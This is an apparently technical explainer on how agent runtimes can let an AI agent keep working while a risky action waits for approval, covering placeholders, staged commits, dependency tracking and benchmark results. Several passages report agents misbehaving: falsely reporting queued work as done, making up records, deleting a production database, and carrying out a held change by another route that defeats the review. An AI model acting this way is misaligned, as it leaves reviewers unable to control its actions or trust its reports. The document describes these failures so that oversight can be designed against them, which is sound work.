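# Hiding the latency of held AI agent actions through asynchronous execution and staged commits

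## What is a held action, and why does it make an agent wait?

An AI agent is a language model that can use software to take actions such as running commands, editing files, changing databases and sending email. Some of these actions can do damage that is hard to repair, so the people who deploy an agent often hold them for a fixed time or until someone approves them. An ordinary agent does nothing until the wait is over. Engineers can recover part of that time by queuing the risky action and letting the agent do other work meanwhile. They call this hiding latency, where latency means the delay between a request and its result.

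### The agent loop

The model in an agent only produces text. To do anything else, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (such as a shell command or a database query) and gives its inputs. The runtime, the program around the model, carries out the call and returns the result as text. The model then uses the result to choose what to do next.

Anthropic illustrates this cycle with a small example in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a package for building agents on its Claude models. A user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The model requests the test command, and the runtime runs it and returns three failures. The model then requests the source file and the test file and receives their contents. Next it requests an edit and a second test run, which passes. The loop ends when the model sends a message with no tool call. A larger job, such as restructuring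 a login module, can take dozens of tool calls, with the model adjusting its approach after each result.

A held action is one the agent has requested but the runtime will not carry out until a delay has passed or someone has approved it. The hold is the period between the request and the decision to run or refuse the action.

A hold stops the agent's loop because the model needs the action's result to decide what to do next, and a held action has no result yet. In Anthropic's SDK, the developer supplies a function that asks the user for permission, and execution pauses until that function returns, indefinitely if necessary. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* also requires, in its message format, that no other message come between a tool call and its result. Requesting several actions in one turn does not avoid the wait, because the runtime collects all the results before the model continues.

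Some runtimes can stop using computing resources during a long hold, although the task still makes no progress. Anthropic's runtime lets the process exit and resume later from a saved session. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a runtime for personal agents that saves the pending call with its arguments and the reasons for it, then sends the user an approval request.

However, the message format does not require the result to be final. A runtime can immediately return a placeholder (called a future or promise) for a result that does not exist yet. In the design of *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), for example, the agent receives an identifier for the pending approval and can go on with other tasks.

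### Timers and decisions

Some holds end when a timer runs out, others when a person or a program approves or rejects the action. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* documents all three for software releases. A wait timer delays a job by one minute to 30 days. A required-reviewers rule stops the job until one of up to six listed people or teams approves it. The project can also let an outside program, such as a monitoring service, approve the job automatically when its conditions are met.

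Timers and approval rules differ in what happens when nobody responds. Under a timer, the action goes ahead unless somebody steps in. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such a cooling-off period before transactions between different organisations' agents clear, so that the people responsible have time to intervene. Under an approval rule, the action waits for an answer, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take. Designers can add a time limit, but then they must decide what happens when it expires. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a scheme for governing agents inside a company, approval lets the action continue and rejection ends it. If the request expires, the action either ends or stays on hold, as the company chooses.

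*Faramesh* (2026) describes a layer that authorises agents' actions, in which a hold can end through a person's answer, a timeout or new information about the rules or the state of the system. A person's approval updates the recorded state rather than running the action directly, and the layer then evaluates the action again under the same rules as before. The second evaluation is useful because an approval can become stale, meaning that its grounds change or someone withdraws it before the action runs.

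### Approval in current agents

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found runtime approval in 15 of them, including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Most of the 15 request approval for single commands or calls, but Devin, another coding agent, requests it for a plan and later for the finished code change. The triggers for these requests vary more. Some systems, in their stricter modes, prompt the user at every action. Others prompt only when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns or would reach outside a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which it can do little harm.

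The user can usually allow or deny a held action, and can often choose to allow that kind of action from then on. A few systems also let the user edit the action's inputs before it runs. Users often have little information to judge by, because the typical prompt shows the raw command on a single line and some show even less.

According to Wang and colleagues, a single request to restructure a login module can trigger dozens of approval prompts in Claude Code, and people tire of them. The common remedies have drawbacks. Choosing "always allow" permanently widens what the agent may do without asking. Automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, by Anthropic's own figure, but the protection depends on how well the sandbox is configured.

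In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. These are self-reports from people recruited largely through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, so the percentage may not apply to developers in general. It does show that a hold does not guarantee close review. An idle agent probably makes this worse by giving the user a reason to answer quickly, though the survey did not test that.

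Wang and colleagues argue for keeping people in these decisions, and they report that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to judge safety. But a later paper, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), cites a comparison of five commercial agents in which users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions by language models. A model can decide in seconds, which leaves little latency to hide, so asynchronous execution and staged commits matter mainly when an action waits for a person or a long timer.

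### A running example

In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database during a development task. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources. The example that follows also uses a live database, which is an obvious place for a hold.

An agent must change the layout of a table in a live database, for instance by splitting one column into two, and then update the application that uses the table. The runtime holds the layout change for 30 minutes. The change itself takes almost no time to run.

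| Part of the task | Duration |
|---|---|
| Work before the agent requests the change | 10 minutes |
| Hold on the change | 30 minutes |
| Independent work: documentation, unrelated tests | 12 minutes |
| Dependent work: adapting the application to the new layout | 20 minutes |

Independent work consists of steps that need neither the result nor the effect of the held action. For example, the agent can write documentation and run unrelated tests whatever the table looks like. A dependent step cannot run correctly until the held action has run. For example, application code that reads the two new columns will fail while the database still has the one old column.

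The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest possible time for the task. Here it runs from the early work, through the hold, to adapting the application. The documentation and the unrelated tests are not on that path, so the agent can do them during the hold.

The agent could also start on the application early, using a private copy of the database that already has the new layout. This is called speculative work because the agent does dependent steps in isolation, assuming that the held action will go through. If the reviewer refuses the change, the agent may have to throw that work away.

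Most of the terms for keeping such work apart from the live system come from databases. Staging means recording a change where the agent can see and use it, without changing the real system. The commit is the moment the change becomes lasting or visible outside the runtime. Rollback means discarding uncommitted changes or restoring the state from before them. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, combines these steps by preparing the changes, validating them together, and then either committing them or rolling them back. A dry run reports what an action would change without changing it. For the table, it might list the columns that the change would add and remove.

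### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The case for holding an action depends on how well a mistake could be fixed afterwards. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies agents' actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible, a scheme it traces to the saga, a 1987 method for handling long database transactions. An action is reversible if some inverse action restores exactly the earlier state. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but a further action, called the compensation, can bring about an acceptable state. For example, cancelling a hotel booking compensates for making it, even if the hotel keeps a fee. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or compensating would take too much money or effort. Sending a confidential email to a stranger is irreversible once the stranger has read it.

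In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) treat an action as exactly restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the party that acted can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. They classify actions separately, as hard to recover from, if repair takes a human, an outside process or unbounded effort.

In trials with SQLite, a small database program, Waghmare and Sufi found that an apparently reversible action can stop being reversible. Deleting a newly created table normally restored the database's logical contents. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remained, so the deletion compensated for the creation without fully reversing it. In a further trial, another user added a row before the deletion. Deleting the table then returned the database to its starting state but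 also destroyed that user's row. The trials used only a few artificial local databases, so they establish that the failure occurs but not how often.

The layout change in the running example can run into the same problem. Right after the commit, an engineer with a good backup could restore the old table. An hour later, customers will have written new records in the new layout, and restoring the backup would erase them. Refusing the change before the commit avoids both the restore and the loss of records.

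### Precedents in processors and operating systems

Computer designers faced the same problem on a far smaller scale. While a slow instruction runs, many processors execute later instructions whose inputs are ready, keep the results in a buffer, and write them to memory in the program's original order once each instruction is final. If an earlier instruction fails, the processor empties the buffer, so the later instructions never change memory. One reason for keeping memory clean, according to *Implementing Interrupts in Pipelined Processors* (Smith and Pleszkun, 1988), is that a program can restart correctly after the operating system fetches data it needs into memory.

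*Rethink the Sync* (Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2006) applies a related idea to files. Some file systems make a program wait at every write until the data is safely on disk, which can slow disk-heavy programs a hundredfold. Others let the program continue at once, but a user may then see a message confirming work that a power failure could still erase. The paper's file system, xsyncfs, returns control to the program immediately but buffers anything it sends to the screen or the network until the writes that output depends on have reached the disk. If the program passes data to another program on the same computer, that program's output has to wait as well. When the operating system cannot trace the dependency, it makes the program wait until the data is on disk.

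On disk-heavy tests, xsyncfs came within 7% of the speed of the fast, unsafe method. Part of the gain came from grouping several writes into one commit, which an agent with a single held action cannot do.

The comparison is also weaker for failures, because disk writes rarely fail but reviewers routinely refuse actions. Nightingale and colleagues chose not to let programs roll back after a failed write, since that would have made the system more complex and slower. Speculator, the earlier system from which xsyncfs took its mechanisms, is closer to an agent's situation. It predicted the result of a slow operation on a remote file, saved the program's state and let the program continue. If the prediction was wrong, it restored the saved state and retried the operation.

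In xsyncfs, the user still sees nothing that depends on a write until that write is safe. Hiding latency from an agent likewise doesn't shorten the hold. The layout change waits 30 minutes whether the agent sits idle or writes documentation, and the reviewer has all 30 minutes to examine the change and stop it.

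## How does an agent carry on while an action is pending?

To write documentation during the 30-minute hold, the agent needs an immediate response to its tool call, even though the table has not changed yet. The runtime returns a placeholder, queues the request and reports the outcome later in a separate message.

### From request to outcome

When the agent requests the layout change, the runtime checks the call against its rules before anything reaches the database. If a rule requires a hold, the runtime saves the request. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), which specifies a checkpoint between agents and their tools, lists what the saved record should contain: the approval route, a deadline, the condition that counts as approval, and a snapshot of every part of the request that the rules depend on. Nobody can edit the snapshot later, and the agent cannot access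 the channel that carries the decision.

The runtime then returns an identifier with the status "pending". This meets the message format's requirement for a result, so the model can take its next turn and choose work that doesn't depend on the held action. The agent may have several held actions at once, and the identifier shows which one a later decision applies to.

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, the runtime accepts only the first outcome it records for a request, whether approval, rejection or expiry, and an approval that arrives after the deadline has no effect. Approval releases exactly the saved request. If the agent has since found a better way to split the column, it must submit a new request, because the reviewer never saw that version.

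If the reviewer approves the action, the runtime carries it out and sends the agent an event with the identifier and the result. The runtime should wait until the action has finished before sending the event, rather than sending it when the reviewer clicks "approve", because an approved database change can still fail. If the reviewer refuses, the runtime sends an event with the refusal and any reason for it.

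If the runtime sends the change to the database and then crashes before recording the reply, its log cannot show after a restart whether the change went through. The scheme therefore requires an idempotency key or an equivalent safeguard in the database. An idempotency key is a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The software released with the paper holds calls and returns the pending status, but it does not yet resume the calls safely after approval.

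In the running example, the sequence looks like this if the reviewer approves the change at the end of the hold:

| Minute | Runtime | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Saves the request and returns a pending identifier | Requests the layout change |
| 10–22 | Keeps the request in the queue | Writes documentation, runs unrelated tests |
| 22–40 | Keeps the request in the queue | Has no independent work left and pauses |
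| 40 | Runs the change and sends the result | Receives the result |
| 40–60 | Carries out ordinary tool calls | Adapts the application |

Without an event at minute 40, the agent would have to keep checking. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of six developers' coding agents and found 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still running. Of 81 commands that hit a time limit, 27 were loops the agent had written to wait for a build or another unfinished job. An agent with no independent work left therefore needs an explicit way to pause until the next event.

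### Suspending the agent instead

Several widely used toolkits stop the whole agent and save its state when an action is held. In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's package for building agents, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval always or only for certain inputs. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the runtime records a call to such a tool without running it. Other calls from the same turn can still run, but at the end of the turn the run pauses and returns a list of pending approvals. The application can then save the state, shut down, and resume the run when the approval decisions arrive.

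If a main agent delegates work to a second agent and one of the second agent's tools needs approval, the main agent's run pauses too. A reviewer can settle only some of the pending requests, in which case those calls continue and the rest pause the run again. If the developer may update the agent or the SDK during a long hold, OpenAI recommends keeping two versions of the SDK installed so that a saved run can resume with the code it started on.

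Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes Code Mode, in which the model writes a short program that calls tools. The runtime stops the program just before a call that needs approval. Once someone approves, the runtime restarts the program from the top, using the recorded results of earlier calls instead of repeating them, then carries out the approved call and continues. Everything after that call has to wait for approval, whether or not it depends on the call's result.

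The other design uses a Workflow, a durable job made of fixed steps, which can wait months or years for approval without keeping an agent running. In Cloudflare's example, an expense claim waits up to seven days. Another example sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24 hours.

A Workflow could also support a non-blocking hold. In the published example, the agent starts the Workflow as a separate job, receives an identifier, and keeps a list of pending approvals, which it uses only to show requests to the people who approve them. A developer could give the model a tool that starts such a job and returns the identifier immediately.

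The word "non-blocking" can mislead here. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) explains a July 2026 change to the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Previously, a tool's server often kept a network connection open while a person read the approval dialogue, and a server restart could lose the paused call. Now the server ends its reply with a request for input and a token that records where it stopped. When the person answers, the agent's software resends the call with the answer and the token.

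While an action is pending, only the server and the connection are free. In Caldeira's demonstration, an agent asks to run a destructive script on a production database, and the agent's control loop stops until the operator answers. The token expires after five minutes, so the demonstration could not support a 30-minute review.

Suspending the agent makes sense when it has nothing else to do, and the model doesn't have to keep track of pending actions. But in the running example, suspension would delay the documentation and the unrelated tests until after the hold.

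Coding agents already avoid this kind of wait for slow commands. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code moves a command to the background after 120 seconds, while Codex returns control to its model after 10 seconds and lets the command continue. They also found that a background process started by one of Claude Code's helper agents ended when the helper finished. A runtime should store held actions separately from the agent's process so that they are not lost when that process ends.

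### Non-blocking approval in a business system

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a work-order system that uses this kind of non-blocking hold. The system gives agents 85 tools for jobs such as creating maintenance tickets and publishing content to shops, and 20 of the tools require approval.

The runtime rates the risk of each call as low, medium, high or critical. It starts from a fixed level for the tool, then raises it if, for example, the call affects more than ten records or can't be undone, and lowers it if the call affects a single record. Calls rated high or critical have to wait for approval, and the rest run immediately. Creating one ticket is low-risk and creating a batch of 50 is medium-risk, so neither has to wait.

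When the runtime holds a call, it saves the tool's name, its inputs, the records those inputs refer to and the risk assessment. It sends a request to the approver and gives the agent a pending identifier and an estimated waiting time. The estimate could help the agent choose between long and short pieces of independent work.

Besides working on other tasks, the agent can tell the user about the delay or plan alternatives. After approval, the runtime restores the saved call and runs it with the original inputs. After a refusal, the runtime returns the approver's reasons. Either way, the agent learns of the decision through an event stream and can use it the next time it plans.

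Pan and Hou compared their interface with a conventional one on 50 tasks. The agent completed 44 tasks with the new interface and 32 with the old, while the average delay rose from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds. They tested the interface as a whole, including its better search and error messages, and did not test non-blocking approval separately. The results therefore do not show how much waiting non-blocking approval saved or how well the model handled pending actions.

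### Speculative Interaction Agents

Research on asynchronous tool calls has produced more measurements. In 2024 Gim, Lee and Zhong proposed asynchronous function calling, which lets a language model keep working and make further calls while earlier ones run. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (2026) uses futures for the same purpose.

*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) extends Gim's method to voice assistants. A conversation feels natural only if the assistant responds within about a second, but an agent that reasons and calls tools can take several seconds. Their agent therefore starts work while the user is still speaking. But the rest of the sentence may change the request, as when a user asks for a message to one colleague and then names another.

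The developers sort the tools by hand into those that only read information and those that change something. The runtime runs read-only calls as soon as their inputs are available. It holds calls that change something until a commit point, when the user has finished speaking and the model has stopped editing its earlier calls. The runtime infers that the model has stopped editing when it either issues a call with a new, higher number or pauses. At the commit point, the runtime releases each held call as soon as any calls it depends on have finished.

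Until then, the model can replace a call by issuing a new one with the same number, or remove a call by giving its number. A held call that the model removes never runs. If a removed call was read-only and has already run, the runtime discards any result the model hasn't seen and notifies the model that it won't arrive. The runtime also cancels calls that depended on the removed one.

To help the model keep track, the runtime shows it a list of the active calls each time it makes a call or receives more of the user's request. The runtime also rejects a final answer given before the user has finished, or a pause when there is nothing left to wait for. In either case, it inserts an error message and lets the model try again.

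Hooper and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several searches to answer, and TinyAgent, a set of personal-assistant tasks on a laptop. They used OpenAI's Realtime API, a cloud service for voice applications, and two small models with three billion parameters each. The small models needed extra training on examples with delayed inputs.

| Model and test | Ordinary agent: accuracy, delay | Speculative agent: accuracy, delay | Speedup |
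|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime, HotpotQA | 71.6%, 4.5 s | 71.0%, 3.6 s | 1.3× |
| OpenAI Realtime, TinyAgent | 54.9%, 7.6 s | 53.2%, 4.4 s | 1.7× |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 68.6%, 2.7 s | 67.5%, 1.2 s | 2.2× |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TinyAgent | 65.6%, 4.1 s | 62.1%, 2.5 s | 1.6× |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 70.4%, 2.3 s | 68.7%, 1.1 s | 2.1× |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TinyAgent | 66.8%, 5.0 s | 65.2%, 2.5 s | 2.0× |

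The cloud model lost 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, and the small models lost between 1.1 and 3.5. The small models needed the special training. With ordinary training on the same kind of task, Qwen2.5-3B scored only 33.4% on HotpotQA and 14.3% on TinyAgent when working asynchronously.

These speedups do not carry over directly to held actions. The runtime waits for the user to finish speaking, and nobody reviews the action for safety before the commit point. The waits also last seconds, and the speech timing and TinyAgent tool delays were simulated.

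The rules for editing a held action would also need to change. In a voice assistant, the model can safely replace a held call under the same number because no one has reviewed the old version. In a safety review, replacing a call this way would let the agent swap the action after the reviewer had read it. Withdrawing a request is less of a problem. An agent that notices a mistake in its layout change should be able to cancel the request, which also saves the reviewer's time.

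### Do models keep track of unfinished actions?

A non-blocking runtime helps only if the model keeps track of what is still pending. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models two or three unrelated tasks at once, such as renaming a file and posting a comment, each with steps in a fixed order. After most calls, the test software returned a notice that the result was not yet available, and the model could wait or switch to another task. The benchmark contains 712 combinations of tasks, and a model passes one only if it completes every task in it correctly.

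GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 19 models, at 38.06%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32.44%, GPT-5 scored 31.32%, and LLaMA-3.1-8B scored lowest, at 1.26%. Newer models have superseded all 19, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

The scores also make coordination look worse than it was. GPT-4.1 completed 67% of the individual tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed about 36% of the combinations, which is close to its actual score. Comparing the same model under different delays shows the effect of delay more clearly. GPT-4o passed 35.5% of the combinations when results came back after zero or one turn, and 26.5% when they took two turns. A 30-minute hold could last dozens of turns.

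Weaker models often started the next step of a task before getting the result it needed, and sometimes invented the missing inputs. Some forgot a task or used a tool that belonged to a different one. Frequent switching between tasks did not guarantee a good score.

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 200 tasks. A main agent hands parts of each task to subagents and keeps working while they run. The test software holds back the subagents' results and delivers them at chosen points. For one result in each task, the researchers specified in advance what the main agent should change, keep, avoid and check again.

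The models scored between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100 for their responses to these results, with Claude Sonnet 5 scoring highest. Scripted solutions scored above 96, so the requirements were achievable. All nine models also completed fewer tasks when results arrived one by one (26.0% on average) than when they arrived together after every subagent had finished (29.7%). The subagents ran separately under the two conditions and could produce different work, which may account for some of the gap.

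Two of the weakest areas resemble problems with held actions. Models averaged 8.6 when a subagent's report arrived twice and 12.2 when a subagent failed or declined its part, which is similar to having a held action refused. Some of these low scores came from agents that finished before the report arrived. In one scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still had a set of plans to deliver, and the shutdown cancelled the subagent. Telling three of the models to rebuild their plan after every result raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

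Approvals should be easier to handle than these reports, because an approval event has an identifier and a clear status, while a subagent's report can invalidate earlier work without any sign that it has. The results of Zeng and colleagues are therefore better evidence of which mistakes to expect with held actions than of how often they would occur.

Models can also take in new information while they are still reasoning. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) built AsyncLLM, software that runs several streams of the same model with shared memory, so one stream can read new input while another reasons. Without extra training, Qwen 3.x models could use a missing detail or a corrected picture that arrived partway through a problem. Corrected pictures helped less when they arrived late, partly because the model had sometimes already answered.

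In one experiment, the agents watched system logs for faults such as memory leaks. An ordinary agent that read each log to the end identified 21 of 34 faults. The asynchronous agent identified 19, but on average it answered after reading little more than half the log and used fewer than half as many computation steps. Without an instruction to ignore unrelated problems, the asynchronous agent overthought them, fell behind the log and scored below 10%.

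Yakushev and colleagues did not test held actions, and their method would probably save little time on them, because after a 30-minute hold it hardly matters whether the agent reads the decision immediately or at the end of its current turn. Faster delivery matters more for a refusal, because the agent may be doing work that the refusal makes useless.

### Errors to guard against

An agent may report a queued action as done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false claims it examined overstated what the work had achieved. In one case an agent passed its tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done", although the requested change was linked to a different copy of the project and had not received the code. A model could make the same mistake if it has prepared a database change and received a reply to its call before the change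 is committed.

Clear information from the runtime reduces such errors. Many command-line programs ask for confirmation before they act. If the runtime gives them no way to receive an answer, some skip the action and still return a success code. This happened with 18 of the 156 commands that Yang and colleagues tested. When their software kept the program waiting and told the agent it was waiting, false claims of success across five models fell from 34 to 9, with no change to the models.

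A placeholder should state that the action has not run, because a word such as "accepted" is ambiguous. The runtime can repeat the list of pending actions at each turn, as Hooper and colleagues do, since the original placeholder may be far back in the conversation by the time a decision arrives. It can also add the list to the agent's final message, so that the user gets an accurate report without waiting for the hold to end, which may take days.

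The agent may also mistake the placeholder for a failure and request the same action again. The reviewer then sees two requests and may approve both. With the layout change, the second attempt would probably fail, but a second payment would go through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents caused far fewer duplicate effects when software checked the outcome of an unclear call before retrying it.

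Idempotency keys can prevent duplicates, but letting the model choose them is risky. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key for retrying a call that had timed out, along with an unneeded extra key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as "Candidate recovery key". The stronger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

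The runtime can avoid the problem by computing the key itself. Pan and Hou's system derives a key from the call's inputs and, if the same key appears again within 24 hours, returns the result of the first call. While the first call is held, it has no result, so the runtime should return its pending identifier instead. But the user may want the same action twice, such as two identical orders, so the agent needs a way to mark the second request as deliberate.

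A more serious error is for the agent to achieve the same effect by another route. While the layout change is waiting, an agent with command-line access might run the equivalent database command directly. It can do this without intending to evade the review, since a model trying to finish its task may treat the hold as an obstacle like any other. Pan and Hou list planning alternatives as something an agent can do while it waits. This is useful when the alternatives are harmless, but one that has the same effect as the held action defeats the hold.

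Rules that apply to a single tool do not prevent this. In OpenAI's SDK, for example, a reviewer can reject a tool for the rest of a run, but the rejection does not cover other tools that could do the same thing. The hold needs to cover the table itself. The runtime can deny all the agent's tools permission to change the table's layout, and use that permission only to carry out the approved request.

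## Which later steps have to wait for the held action?

While the layout change is on hold, the runtime has to sort the agent's other tool calls into those that can run now and those that must wait. A call released too early may fail or damage data, and holding back a harmless call delays the agent unnecessarily.

### Four kinds of dependence

Suppose the layout change splits a column of full names into separate columns for given names and surnames. A later step may depend on that change in four ways.

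A step has an output dependence if it needs a value that the change returns. If the database makes a backup before the split and returns the backup's identifier, the agent can't finish the recovery instructions without that identifier. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of failures in agents' tool use, describes a refund that returns the identifier R42. A later notification has to quote R42 rather than an identifier from another refund.

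A state dependence arises when two steps use the same data and at least one of them changes it. The adapted application, for example, needs the two new columns. The order can matter even if the later step would run without error. If the agent deletes duplicate customers during the hold, the split will apply to different rows than the reviewer saw. Two steps that only read the table can run in either order.

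An outcome dependence exists when the agent must see the held action's result before it can choose its next step. For example, the split may fail on some names, such as those with only one word. If none fail, the agent moves on to the application. It could correct a dozen failures by hand, but thousands might mean that the new layout is wrong.

Finally, a permission dependence exists when a rule allows a step only if someone has approved the held action. For example, the agent could email other teams that the old column will disappear without needing anything from the database, but the company may forbid it to send the email until the reviewer approves the change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that the system carrying out an action check such conditions at the commit, including that a valid approval covers the exact action and that any required earlier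 steps have finished.

A permission dependence can end as soon as the reviewer approves, while the other three last until the change has run. If the email goes out on approval and the change then fails, recipients will have been told about a change that did not happen, so a careful developer would make the email wait for the result too.

### Why outcome dependence is hard to declare

The runtime can detect an output dependence by finding a placeholder among the call's inputs. A developer can declare state dependences once for each tool by listing what the tool reads and writes, and can write permission dependences as rules. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) combines all three. Its runtime orders calls by their references to earlier results and by the resources they touch, and a separate checker confirms that every destructive call followed a proposal the user had accepted.

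Outcome dependence does not fit any of these methods because it exists before the agent has written the next call, which leaves a developer with nothing to label. It may also exist between the same two tools in one task but not in another, depending on what the user wants and what the first result contains.

Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, point out that a system can prepare both branches of a simple if-else choice in advance and pick one when the result arrives. For more complex choices, their system sends the results back to the model, which plans again.

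Even a complete record of a finished task does not show which results the agent relied on. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) reconstructed dependencies from the logs of tool-using, coding and web agents. In one set of logs, nothing showed which read the agent had used, so *GRADE* had to link each important database write to every earlier read. A shared file or row shows that two steps had access to the same thing but does not prove that one relied on the other.

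This leaves the model to recognise that it needs an outcome, and models sometimes fail to. In one task from Zeng and colleagues, agents had to recover data from an encrypted database log. Two agents succeeded when all reports arrived together but failed when the reports came one at a time. They opened the database before any report had arrived, then made up records from assumptions instead of decoding the log. Both cases illustrate an agent ignoring an outcome dependence, though they do not prove that the timing caused the error.

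### Dependency graphs

Engineers usually draw these relations as a dependency graph, in which each call is a point with an arrow to every call that must wait for it. Any call that can't be reached by following arrows from the held action is independent of it.

In Kim and colleagues' system, LLMCompiler, a model writes such a graph before any tool runs. When asked how much Microsoft's market value must grow to exceed Apple's, the model plans two searches, which can run at once, and a calculation. The calculation contains the placeholders $1 and $2, which the runtime replaces with the search results. Across several tests, the system was up to 3.7 times as fast as an agent that read each result before making its next call.

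An agent or developer may also specify dependencies that the task does not need. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models judge the relations among 50,011 tools. The models marked 43,087 relations as hard, meaning that one tool needs another's output or the change it makes, and 104,416 as soft, meaning that an order is usual but not compulsory. These counts suggest that a runtime that enforced every usual order would delay many calls that could safely run. They do not measure the share of waiting that is unnecessary in real tasks, because the models judged the tools in general.

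How many later steps a held action blocks also depends on how the runtime schedules the graph. Some runtimes work in layers, starting with the calls that have no dependencies, then running those that depend only on the first layer. If the runtime finishes each layer before starting the next, one held action in the first layer blocks every call in the second, even calls that don't depend on it. LLMCompiler starts each call as soon as its inputs are ready, which suits long holds better.

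### How AsyncFC works

AsyncFC, which Feng, Mao and colleagues introduced in *Concurrency without Model Changes*, builds the graph while the agent works. It doesn't need an advance plan or a retrained model.

When the model makes a call, the runtime queues it and immediately returns a placeholder. AsyncFC rewrites the tools' descriptions so that the model can pass a placeholder to a later call. In the running example, the agent could request the split, receive a placeholder for the backup's identifier, and pass it to a call that saves the recovery instructions. The runtime would fill in the real identifier before running the second call. If the developer supplies an example of a tool's result, the runtime creates a separate placeholder for each field, so the agent can pass on the identifier without the rest of the result.

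Between the model's turns, the runtime inserts messages that match placeholders to any results that have arrived. When the model needs an actual value to continue, it calls `await_future` and waits. An agent can use this call to express an outcome dependence.

To handle state dependences, developers label each tool with what it reads and writes, using paths like those of files and folders. The split might write to `/database/customers`, and a documentation tool might write to `/docs`. A label can cover one item or everything below it. It can also take part of its path from the call's inputs, such as a table name, or from the current session, such as the agent's working folder. AsyncFC treats a tool without labels as if it read and wrote everything.

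The scheduler takes calls from the queue in the order the model made them. It admits the call at the front once the paths it touches are known, then compares the call's labels with those of earlier calls that have not finished. A conflicting call waits for the earlier ones. Any other call goes to a worker process, which waits for real values to replace any placeholders in the inputs and then runs the call. Later calls can proceed while a call waits in a worker, but not while one is stuck at the front of the queue.

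If a call fails, AsyncFC cancels every later call that depends on it, directly or through other calls, and leaves independent calls alone. It reports to the model which call failed and which ones it cancelled.

### The limit on the speedup

Feng and colleagues give the greatest possible speedup, R, as:

R = (T_LLM + T_tool) / max(T_LLM, T_cp)

T_LLM is the total time the model spends generating text. T_tool is the sum of the running times of all tool calls. T_cp is the sum for only the calls on the critical path, the longest chain of calls that must run in order.

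The numerator is the time an ordinary agent takes, with the model and the tools running one after the other. The denominator is the time under ideal conditions. Independent tools run in parallel, which reduces T_tool to T_cp, and the model writes while they run, so the total is the longer of T_cp and the model's writing time.

For example, suppose the model writes for 20 seconds and makes three calls of 10 seconds each, and the third call needs the second's output. T_tool is 30 seconds and T_cp is 20, so R is 50/20, or 2.5. If the three calls form a single chain, each needing the previous call's output, T_cp rises to 30 and R falls to about 1.7. With a single chain, R cannot exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only when the model and the tools need equal time.

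Even these figures assume that the model can write each call before the previous result arrives. If it has to read every result first, the task takes the full 50 seconds and there is no speedup. Placeholders can also make the model write more, such as extra calls to `await_future`. If they lengthen its writing time by a fraction α, (1 + α)T_LLM replaces T_LLM in the formula's denominator.

### What the experiments found

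Feng and colleagues tested AsyncFC on general tool use, web search, software repair and multi-step questions. Their benchmarks included the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a set of tool-use tests, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in open-source software. They compared AsyncFC with ordinary agents that made one call at a time or ran all the calls from a single turn in parallel.

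| Test and model | Sample | Ordinary agent | Accuracy: ordinary, AsyncFC | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL web search, GPT-4o | 31 pairs | One call at a time | 54.8%, 53.2% | 1.26× |
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | 300 tasks | One call at a time | 47.6%, 44.3% | 1.40× |
| BFCL multi-turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 tasks | Parallel calls | 62.0%, 65.3% | 1.17× |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 50 pairs | One call at a time | 75.0%, 75.0% | 1.24× |

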